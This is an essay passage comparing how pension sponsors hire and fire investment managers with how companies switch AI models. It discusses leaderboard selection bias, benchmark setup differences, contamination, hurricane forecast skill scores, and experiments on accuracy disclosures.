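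The draft also compared 660 firings with the hirings that replaced them, and found that sponsors would have earned more by not switching. The published version found no difference. Even then, switching loses money, because moving an account costs perhaps 1% to 2% of its value.

Sponsors had reason to think that good managers stay good for a while. In related work with Jeffrey Busse, Goyal and Wahal found that the best domestic stock portfolios of institutional managers continued to outperform for up to a year. But top performers took in a lot of new money, and their risk-adjusted returns fell sharply in the year after it arrived, much as Berk and Green's model predicts. A sponsor's search also takes time, with written proposals, a shortlist and presentations to a committee, so part of the year of outperformance may be over before the new manager starts.

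Managers of international stocks seem to be an exception, since they still beat the market by 9.8% after sponsors hired them. But beating a market index doesn't by itself show that sponsors chose well. If most international managers beat the index in those years, a sponsor could have hired almost any of them and looked skillful.

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) examined 5,245 decisions by US sponsors between 2002 and 2017, comparing each hired manager with others who offered the same kind of investment at the time. In the three years after each decision, the hired managers earned 0.93 percentage points less than those the sponsors had passed over. Public pension funds accounted for the whole shortfall, with a gap of 1.17 points, while other sponsors did about as well as if they had picked at random.

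Past returns and personal connections both influenced who got hired. The average candidate had slightly less than a 1% chance of winning a given contract. A candidate at the 75th percentile of past performance had about a 29% better chance than one at the 25th. Knowing someone at the sponsor improved the odds by 18%, and a strong connection improved them by 69%.

The comparison allowed for lasting differences between firms, which makes it less likely that connected managers were hired only because they were better. Connections also mattered most for small firms and first-time hires, about which sponsors have the least other information. Sponsors did not benefit from these connections, since connected managers earned no higher returns afterwards, even after adjusting for volatility, and charged no lower fees.

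### Choices that have to be defended

An employee choosing a fund for their organization may pick one they expect to do worse if the choice is easier to justify, which a person investing their own savings has no reason to do. Suppose a pension officer is choosing between two managers. The first has an excellent recent record, and the officer gives it a 50% chance of beating the market. The second has a poor record, but the officer has met its new team and gives it a 55% chance. The board will blame the officer 20% of the time if the first manager disappoints, but 60% of the time if the second does, because anyone could have seen its poor record.

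The officer's chance of blame is 0.50 × 20% = 10% with the first manager and 0.45 × 60% = 27% with the second. An officer who reads the record correctly and cares about keeping the job will hire the first, although the pension fund would do better with the second.

Jones and Martinez, in *Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows*, tested whether sponsors' money followed their expectations, using surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which sponsors rated the managers they employed on past and expected performance. Sponsors expected good past performers to do well again, but past returns influenced where they put their money even after accounting for those expectations. A manager who moved from the bottom to the top of the ranking on past returns gained about 30% in assets, while a similar move in expected performance made little difference. Consultants' recommendations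 also attracted money beyond their effect on expectations. Neither past returns, sponsors' expectations, nor consultants' recommendations reliably predicted later returns.

Jones and Martinez conclude that sponsors follow past returns and consultants because both are easy to defend to superiors and, if necessary, in court. The idea goes back to 1992, when Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny suggested that a treasurer's office might hire a star to avoid criticism and fire a poor performer as a scapegoat.

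Their test has a gap because sponsors rated only managers they already employed, while the money flows include new clients, whose expectations the survey did not measure. The data would look much the same if new clients hired managers because they expected good returns to continue, rather than to protect themselves from blame. The poor choices of public pension funds are at least consistent with the argument about blame, since their decisions are open to public criticism.

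Having to justify a decision can also slow an organization down. Jones and Martinez learned from people in the industry that sponsors often put poorly performing managers on a watch list for several months before replacing them. This makes sponsors less likely to drop a manager after one bad quarter, though a few more months of returns provide little evidence of the manager's skill.

### How quickly companies change AI models

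Changing AI models is much easier than changing investment managers. Many software developers use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single connection. It publishes how much text each model processes, measured in tokens (the word fragments developers pay for).

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. After three major releases, use of the new model jumped immediately and leveled off within a few weeks. The effect on other models varied. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but competitors' models did not visibly lose use. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with. None of them lost use at the same time, so much of Gemini's use was probably new.

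*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to December 2025. The ten most popular models that month had about 60% of all use on OpenRouter, up from about 30% in September. None of them had been released as of February. The top model usually kept its place for only a few months. Among model developers, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year and Google's at just over 40% mid-year, and then xAI took customers from both with a cheap coding model.

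These figures probably overstate how often a typical company drops an AI advisor. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software businesses, programming makes up about half of recent use, and a few heavy users can shift the totals. Much of the turnover also comes from customers upgrading to the next version from the same developer.

Fradkin found that popular apps use several models at once, but this could be because different people using the same app each have a favorite. Demirer and colleagues had better evidence about individual customers because they could follow separate firms on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think the firms were trying the others out.

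A firm that still gives some work to models it does not rely on is partly protected from the hot stove effect, because it keeps seeing their results. How much it learns depends on whether anyone scores those results. A model that gets only a few miscellaneous tasks may also look better or worse than it would on the firm's main work.

### Record, score, price or novelty

Developers might switch models because of how well a model has served them, or because a rival scores higher on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), is cheaper, or is new. The data rule out some simple explanations.

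Customers do not choose models by benchmark scores alone. If they did, the highest-scoring model at each price would take nearly all the business. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it scored lower on a coding test (60.4% compared with 72.9%) and cost more per million tokens of input ($3 compared with $1.25). The comparison is not quite fair to Gemini, because OpenRouter first offered it in a free version that limited how much each developer could use. But the broader figures show the same pattern. In December 2025, at least 90% of the text on OpenRouter went through models scoring no higher than about 0.6 on a combined benchmark index, when the best available model scored above 0.7.

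Price does not explain the choices either. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet they had only about a quarter of the use in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues did find that when several companies sell access to the same model, a 1% lower price went with slightly more than 1% more use. But this is weak evidence about how price affects switching between different models, because quality changes too.

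Programmers switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet immediately after it launched. Price can hardly be the reason, since the two models cost nearly the same. Programmers may have switched because of the new model's better test results, its publicity, its predecessor's reputation, or their own experience trying it on their code, which they could do the same day.

Programmers could have switched this quickly in response to experience, because a busy team could collect hundreds of results in a few days. If experience drives switching, customers with slower feedback should take longer. Demirer and colleagues found that use for marketing and trivia did lag behind programming. Legal work, however, moved to new models about as readily as programming, although a lawyer may wait months to learn whether advice was sound.

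Neither OpenRouter's public figures nor the Azure data record whether the models' answers were right, so a company that switched after three serious errors looks the same as one that switched after reading a headline. A researcher would need to know what went wrong before each switch, and how often similar companies with no such errors switched anyway. Without that data, fast turnover is not evidence of performance chasing, since switching quickly is sensible if each new model really is better.

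In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and found that some early users of a model kept using it far longer than people who arrived later. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect and attribute it to a model being the first to meet a particular need. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Such investors benefit from customer loyalty, so the interpretation deserves some caution.

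A shorter wait for the next model could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a better model comes out at the start of month five and everyone switches to it. Customers who joined at the start of month one will have stayed four months, and those who joined at the start of month four will have stayed one, even though both groups were equally loyal. Early users may also be more committed developers, who build a product around a model and then find it hard to switch.

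### Abandoned AI projects

Companies also drop AI projects altogether. According to CIO Dive, S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe in 2025. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before putting them to use. *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported the same figures as a sign of weariness with AI.

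Figures on how many companies abandoned most of their AI projects are weak evidence that companies gave up on AI because of bad results. The main obstacles that companies named were cost, data privacy and security, all of which can arise with an AI that makes no mistakes. Companies also run trial projects to find out cheaply what doesn't work. A company that tries ten projects and keeps four has abandoned most of them, but it ends up using AI in four times as many places as a company that tries two and keeps one.

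According to S&P Global's summary of the same research, 27% of organizations investing in AI had adopted generative AI throughout the organization, up from 13% the year before. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) found that businesses in every region and sector it tracks were still increasing their use of AI and their planned spending on it. These companies seem to have moved their money to other AI projects, unlike fund investors who withdraw theirs after a bad year.

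Organizations were still complaining about cost in mid-2026. In a press release, EY (2026) reported that most senior leaders in its US survey were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. EY has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on such decisions, but executives can at least see rising bills directly.

Companies find it harder to observe whether the AI is doing good work. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) describes a newer S&P survey in which many projects were stuck in limited use. Companies thought most projects were delivering value but struggled to measure the return consistently. Without a reliable record of returns, a company cannot chase performance in the strict sense. Its managers must base their decisions on the AI's cost, their general impression of it and what they can defend. None of these surveys estimated what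 abandoned projects would have earned, so we can't tell from them whether companies dropped the right ones.

### An organization that keeps score

Unlike most companies, the US National Hurricane Center keeps a record of how accurate its forecasts have been. After each season it compares every forecast with the storm's actual path and strength. It also publishes the errors of its Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, so its forecasters can cite more than the latest storm when they defend a decision.

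Its main rule is to compare models only on the same forecasts. Otherwise a model that was unavailable during the hardest storm would look better than one that ran throughout. A model that is often missing would shrink the shared set, so the center leaves out any that was available less than two-thirds of the time. It then turns the comparison with its simple baseline model into a skill score:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − model error) / baseline error

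Cangialosi and colleagues give the following average errors in predicting storms' positions in 2025, in nautical miles:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 31 | 81 | 169 | 27 | 53 | 112 |
| Google DeepMind | 26 | 67 | 173 | 28 | 45 | 87 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 31 | 87 | 162 | 26 | 57 | 121 |
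| European model | 38 | 103 | 175 | 35 | 71 | 136 |
| US global model (GFS) | 46 | 129 | 362 | 30 | 78 | 159 |
| Simple baseline | 89 | 294 | 429 | 72 | 231 | 404 |

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the DeepMind model had a skill of 77% and the US global model 56%. At five days, the US model's error was more than twice the European model's. An office that judged its advisors on that result alone would have dropped the US model. But in the eastern Pacific, the US model's one-day forecasts were better than the European model's.

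Comparing forecasts with the baseline also keeps the center from blaming itself when storms are unusually hard to predict. The official forecasts of Atlantic storm strength missed the government's target for 2025, and their average error at three days was 45% higher than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 65% over the same period because so many storms strengthened suddenly, so the forecasters' skill relative to the baseline rose from 43% to 50%. A board that looked only at the missed target might have replaced forecasters whose skill had improved.

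The center can blend its models, so one with a worse record can still be worth keeping. Suppose two unbiased models have typical errors of 60 and 100 miles along a given direction, and their errors are uncorrelated. The best blend gives the first model 74% of the weight and has a typical error of 51 miles, better than the first model alone. The benefit shrinks as the two models' errors become more correlated, and it disappears once the correlation reaches 0.6.

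This is one reason to keep conventional models alongside the new ones. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett says that AI and conventional models make different types of errors, which helps forecasters see the full range of what a storm might do. Pension sponsors can also spread money among managers, but they pay each one a fee on the money it manages, whereas a forecaster can consult another model without giving up the others.

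The center also adopted AI in stages. After the early tests and the experimental 2025 season, it planned to review which models to include in its 2026 consensus forecasts.

The DeepMind model has so far kept its lead, which newly hired pension managers mostly failed to do. Local 10 reports figures for the 2026 season up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The model had the smallest position errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the central Pacific. It also beat the official forecasts.

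Hogsett nevertheless says that the official forecast is more skillful than any individual model. It did beat every model in the center's three-year comparisons, but those do not include DeepMind's. DeepMind's model forecast position better than the center did in 2025, and copying it would have cut the official three-day error in the Atlantic by 18%. Forecasters could not have known this in advance, and the Atlantic comparison covers only 11 storms. With similar results from a second season, they have good reason to give the model more weight on position than they did in 2025.

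Forecasters also care about consistency, because people planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't shift sharply every six hours. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official four- and five-day forecasts changed less from one to the next than those of the leading models they compared. They did not include the DeepMind model in that test, so its accuracy record alone is not enough to decide how closely forecasters should follow it from one advisory to the next.

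## How published track records mislead

The National Hurricane Center scores its advisors itself, but most people choosing a fund or an AI system rely on figures published by the seller or a ranking site. Even an accurate figure can lead people to expect too much, for reasons beyond the sampling error in any short record.

### Publishing only the winners

Fund companies sometimes start several funds privately, see how they perform, and then open some of them to the public. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in this incubation period beat other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk. They attracted more money once they opened, but their advantage disappeared.

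Luck alone can produce an impressive track record. Suppose a company with no investing skill starts a dozen funds, and each fund's return typically differs from the market's by 10 percentage points a year. On average, the best of the twelve will beat the market by about 16 points in its first year. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put over $2 billion into that fund, but its performance after it opened was mediocre.

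Gibson and Finke (2014) note that companies often close their unsuccessful incubated funds without ever publicizing them, so investors can't tell how many other funds were incubated alongside a successful one. But Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds companies released had underperformed during incubation. Companies tended to launch these funds in categories that were already attracting a lot of money.

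AI developers can also hide weaker results on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena published scores only for publicly available models, so a developer could test many variants, release the top scorer and withhold the other results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

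Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each of which truly wins half of its contests, and collects 500 votes on each. The standard error of each win rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.24 percentage points

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points, the variant with the highest score will therefore seem to win about 3.4 points more often than it really does (1.54 × 2.24).

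Arena reports ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. With R_A and R_B for the ratings of two models,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 Elo points, so the bias in the example is about 24 points. Singh and colleagues presented a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 100 points. Arena replied that this figure depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores, and put the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is a much more plausible estimate of the effect of luck.

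Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. If the ten variants' true win rates also vary by 2.24 points, the top scorer will seem 4.9 points better than the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. Choosing the top scorer then helps users, although its score still overstates how good it is.

New votes gradually remove the part of the score due to luck. If the chosen variant receives another 2,000 votes after release, the 3.4-point bias falls to 0.7. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* rules, last updated in April 2026, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until the model receives enough new votes.

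The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say Arena gave a few large developers an undisclosed advantage, while Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed. Neither side is neutral, since Arena is defending its own policy, and Singh and several coauthors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

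### Records that disappear

Averages can also mislead after publication if the worst performers drop out of them. Suppose 100 funds return an average of 6%, and the ten worst, which average −3%, close. The other 90 average 7%, so anyone who looks only at funds still on sale will overestimate the average return by one percentage point. Closures are likely to have this effect in practice. *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) found that fund companies are more likely to close established funds with low total returns.

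AI models disappear from comparisons too. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. In its current rules, Arena promises to publicly list every model it removes from the voting.

The missing records of retired models matter little to someone choosing between two current models, but they matter more to someone judging a developer. If a company has released ten models and withdrawn the eight weakest, anyone who looks only at the remaining two is likely to expect too much of its next one.

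Retirements can also distort the ratings of the remaining models, because Arena has to compare some models indirectly. Suppose model A beat model B 60% of the time last year, and B beats model C 60% of the time this year. The Elo formula implies that A would beat C 69% of the time. But if people mostly asked for essays last year and mostly ask for computer code this year, that estimate may be badly wrong. If A has been retired, it can't be matched against C to reveal the mistake.

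### A different test setup

Funds can earn their early returns under conditions that later investors will not have. According to *Star Creation*, a law review article, some companies give their incubated funds subsidies that end once the funds open to the public. Incubated funds are also usually small, and Berk and Green's model assumes that managers find it harder to apply their skill to a large fund.

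An AI's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, runs models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features, which for OpenAI's models preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

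| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup and loses to it by 2 on the adapted one. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The last figure for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the setup but gives the adapted scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

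Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the standard setup. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its successor, gave the 99.9% figure. A reader who compared the two scores would see a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the standard setup was 55 points, and the other 37 came from changing the setup.

OpenAI had argued for that change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. ARC Prize responded that a standard setup without developers' special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to report scores from both setups.

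Which score is more useful depends on how the buyer will run the model. A company that uses OpenAI's service with both features turned on should give more weight to the adapted score, while one whose software discards the model's reasoning after each step should expect something closer to the standard score. The amount of reasoning also matters, mostly on the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low setting and 62.7% at its maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

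### Questions the AI has already seen

An investment strategy will look good on past prices if its designers used those same prices to devise it. A language model has the same advantage if test questions and their answers were in its training data. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on new questions, but 20% of a test's questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score will be

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 70% = 76%

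Outsiders usually can't tell how many test questions have leaked into a model's training data, because developers rarely publish that data. Singh and colleagues measured a related effect by training models on data from Arena and testing them on ArenaHard, a separate set of similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on similar questions was enough to raise the score, even without leaked test questions.

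Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a developer could gain as much in votes from real people. That objection is fair, but the experiment does show that training for one kind of test can greatly improve a model's performance on it. A user who asks other kinds of questions may see little of that improvement.

Keeping the questions secret helps prevent direct leaks. ARC Prize reports top scores only on puzzles it has not published, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still warns of new forms of contamination in leading models.

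### When the product changes

A fund keeps its name and its past returns when its manager leaves. Evans found that managers with better risk-adjusted returns are more likely to be promoted, so the manager responsible for a good record may no longer run the fund.

The AI model that earned a score may differ from the one released to the public. In April 2025, Arena disclosed that Meta had customized the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also added the publicly released version as a separate entry. Under its current rules, if Arena tests a model before release and the public version turns out to be different, it removes the model until it can test it again.

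Models also change after release. In September 2026, V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles. An updated version scored 78.1% in October, but both versions scored 94.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1. A company that had tested the September version would have underestimated the new one on some problems but not others.

An update can make a model better on tests but worse to work with. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-2 (95.8% versus 95.0%). But *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative user reactions and says the model often fails to work out what users want, a problem Mowshowitz had thought was in the past. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its new models nice to work with. Mowshowitz's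 account is one commentator's reading of users' opinions and includes no comparison of the two versions on the same everyday tasks.

A long record can hide a change for the worse. Suppose an AI was right on 810 of 900 questions, or 90%, before an update that lowered its accuracy to 70%. After another 100 questions, its overall record is

(810 + 70) / 1,000 = 88%

With 9,900 earlier answers instead of 900, the record would still show 89.8%.

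### Averages over the wrong tasks

A single score also depends on how many tasks of each kind are in the test. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time when it edits letters and 60% of the time when it answers tax questions. On a test that is 80% editing and 20% tax questions, it scores 88%. For a user whose requests are 20% editing and 80% tax questions, it will be right 67% of the time. A rival that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of task would score lower on the test but give this user more correct answers.

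Investment funds have a similar problem. A fund that holds both shares and bonds reports one return, from which an investor can learn little about how its bonds alone would do. The fund's average return over a decade of mostly rising markets is also a poor guide for someone who wants protection in a slump.

In an extreme case from ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its average, 60%, is more than 20 points away from each of those scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had nearly the same scores on the first two tests (96.5% and 83.9%) but scored 72.4% on the third. Different setups may explain some of that gap, but a buyer who knew only the first two scores would have had no reason to expect it.

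A model's average score can also rise because of gains on only a few kinds of task. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra took a substantial lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on the GDPx benchmark, with the gains concentrated in science-heavy fields. A company with no scientific work might see no benefit from switching.

### Which errors shrink with more data

More data corrects errors that come from luck. It does little about a record that measures the wrong thing, as the examples above show when each record grows a hundredfold but is otherwise the same:

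| Example | Overstatement now | With 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten equally good variants | 3.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Average that leaves out the ten worst funds in every 100 | 1 point | 1 point |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score, for a user of the standard setup | 30 points | 30 points |
| Test with 20% of its questions leaked | 6 points | 6 points |
| Record made up of 90% old and 10% new answers | 18 points | 18 points |
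| Editing test, for a user who mostly asks about tax | 21 points | 21 points |

Different data, such as the closed funds' returns or results on new questions, does help with the bottom five. After an update, waiting also works if the AI doesn't change again. Once the user in the example has 10,000 answers from the new version, the 900 old ones inflate its measured accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

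More data can make a misleading score more convincing. Suppose an AI scores 76% on a test that includes questions it has already seen, but is right only 70% of the time on new ones. Expanding the test from 500 to 50,000 questions of the same kind shrinks the score's margin of error from about 3.7 points either way to 0.4, but the score still overstates the AI's accuracy on new questions by 6 points.

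## Which disclosures help people rely on AI appropriately

US regulators have spent decades trying to stop past returns from misleading fund investors. They require fund companies to report returns over standard periods and print a warning beside them. A modified version of the standard periods would also help AI users. The warning has mostly failed, and experiments on AI advice suggest more useful disclosures.

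### Standard periods and a standard warning

Fund companies that advertise past returns in the US usually do so under Rule 482 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to FINRA's *Notice To Members 91-79*, the rule requires them to show returns over one, five and ten years, so they can't pick whichever period looks best. An AI seller that chose its own period could mislead people with accurate numbers. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and answers 50 new test questions every month. Its score in the best month of a year will average about 89% by luck alone.

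Calendar periods suit AI less well than they suit funds, because an AI product may go through several versions within a year. A better rule would be to report all results since the current version's release, with the previous version's results shown separately.

The advertisement must also warn that past performance does not guarantee future results, that investors may lose money, and that current performance may be lower or higher than the figures quoted (text reproduced by Chan Robles, an online law library). The SEC amended these requirements in its *Final Rule* (2003), and in a notice (2025) it called Rule 482 the most important of its special advertising rules for funds.

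### Why the warning fails

The best-known test of the SEC's warning, *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010), showed people advertisements for funds that had beaten the market. Some advertisements had no warning, while others displayed one with varying prominence (CBS News, *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*). The SEC's warning reduced neither people's willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. A stronger warning, which told people that high returns generally don't last, looked much more promising.

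In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) investigated why the standard warning fails. They showed 167 people advertisements for two imaginary funds with the same average return. One fund's returns rose steadily and the other's had no pattern. On a nine-point scale, the average preference for the rising fund was 5.6 when people saw four quarters of returns and 7.0 when they saw eleven. The warning made no detectable difference, although 81% of the people who saw it later picked it out of a list.

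These people agreed with the warning but took it to mean that past performance is a helpful, if uncertain, guide to the future. That overstates how useful past performance is for judging most funds, but it is about right for an AI. Many chatbots display a similar warning that the AI can make mistakes. Users probably know this already, and it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

Johnson and colleagues then showed 120 people a fund advertisement with one of three warnings. About a third saw a stronger warning, which said that, according to scientific research, funds do no better than luck and their past performance is irrelevant. Their average likelihood of buying the fund was 5.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.6 among those who saw the standard warning. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement had no clear effect. In a further experiment with 70 people, the stronger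 wording removed a preference for a fund with eight good quarters over one with four, but its effect on how people would divide $1,000 between the two funds was too small to distinguish from chance.

The stronger warning would be a bad template for AI disclosures because it works by telling people to disregard the track record, and an AI's record on similar questions is often the best evidence they have.

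Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, tested a new warning, which told people that some investors go by past performance but that funds with low fees do best. In three experiments, 1,600 people chose between two imaginary funds 60 times, seeing both funds' returns after each choice. Both funds followed the US stock market with random variation, and the only lasting difference was that one charged lower fees.

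| Participants and funds | Chose the cheaper fund with no warning | With the standard warning | With the warning about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Experienced investors, managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| People who had never bought stocks, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning did not raise the share of participants who chose the cheaper fund in any experiment. Among experienced investors choosing between managed funds, it strengthened the tendency to pick whichever fund had just done better. Practice raised the share of good choices by only 5 to 10 percentage points over the 60 rounds.

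The warning about fees could easily guide people because the cheaper fund was always the better choice and the warning's wording made this nearly explicit. AI advice has no single rule like this. The closest equivalent is to tell users how often the AI is right on their kind of question and how often they would be right without it.

### Accuracy labels in a market for AI

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy labels help people choose among AI systems. In the study, 330 people made 30 yes-or-no decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a right answer and found out immediately whether the answer was right.

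Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. Those bad systems had done well in testing but failed in use because their training data was poor. One more group, which had nine bad systems, also saw the quality of the training data, so they could be certain which system was good.

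The scores changed which systems people used. The table compares the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems with the share expected if people had picked at random among the high scorers.

| Bad systems out of ten | Went to a bad system, no scores | Went to a bad system, with scores | Expected from a random pick among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
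| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less effectively as bad systems became more common. They calculate that the share of decisions going to bad systems was 15 percentage points too high when six of the ten systems were bad, and 55 points too high when nine were. But those figures seem to count the misleading systems as a share of all ten systems, rather than as a share of those with high scores. By the comparison in the table, people used the scores about as well as possible with six bad systems and fairly well with nine. The scores had become less informative because most of the high-scoring systems were now bad.

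People were much worse at deciding whether to use an AI at all. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that participants would be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six bad systems, a system picked at random would be right 45% of the time, and one picked from the high scorers 65%. Most people should therefore have avoided the AI without scores and used it with them, but the scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated. With and without scores combined, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were.

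Even so, the scores raised earnings by 36 coins per ten decisions with three bad systems and 24 with six, or roughly one extra right answer in each case. With nine bad systems, the scores raised earnings by 8 coins, which could be due to chance, while full information raised them by 91 coins, or three extra right answers in ten. But even people who could see which system was good delegated only about 58% of their decisions to it, and they got about five fewer right answers in 30 than if they had always delegated.

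The experiment overstates the benefit of accuracy scores in one way, because real systems are seldom right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so avoiding the bad ones would usually help people less. It also understates the benefit, because participants saw new systems in every round and could not build up experience with any one of them.

### The AI's accuracy and one's own

An AI's published accuracy figure is of limited use to people who misjudge their own ability. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and then kept their own answer or took the AI's. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and half the participants learned how many.

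| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it? | First guess right | Final answer right | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 31% | 26% | 22% |
| 20% | Yes | 25% | 25% | 14% |
| 40% | No | 40% | 38% | 24% |
| 40% | Yes | 42% | 44% | 17% |
| 60% | No | 38% | 48% | 25% |
| 60% | Yes | 36% | 46% | 23% |

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosing the weakest AI's accuracy restored people's performance to what it would have been without the AI. Disclosure did stop people from doing worse than their own first guesses. But people ended up with about a quarter of their answers right whether or not they were told the AI's accuracy, because those who were told happened to start from a lower level. The evidence that disclosure reduced reliance on bad advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved the final answers.

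People who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, so disclosure changed little for the best AI, whose accuracy was 60%. Participants advised by this AI were about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were right. Because they didn't know their own accuracy, the AI seemed no better than they were, and they seldom switched to its answer. If they had always taken its answer, they would have been right 60% of the time instead of 46% to 48%.

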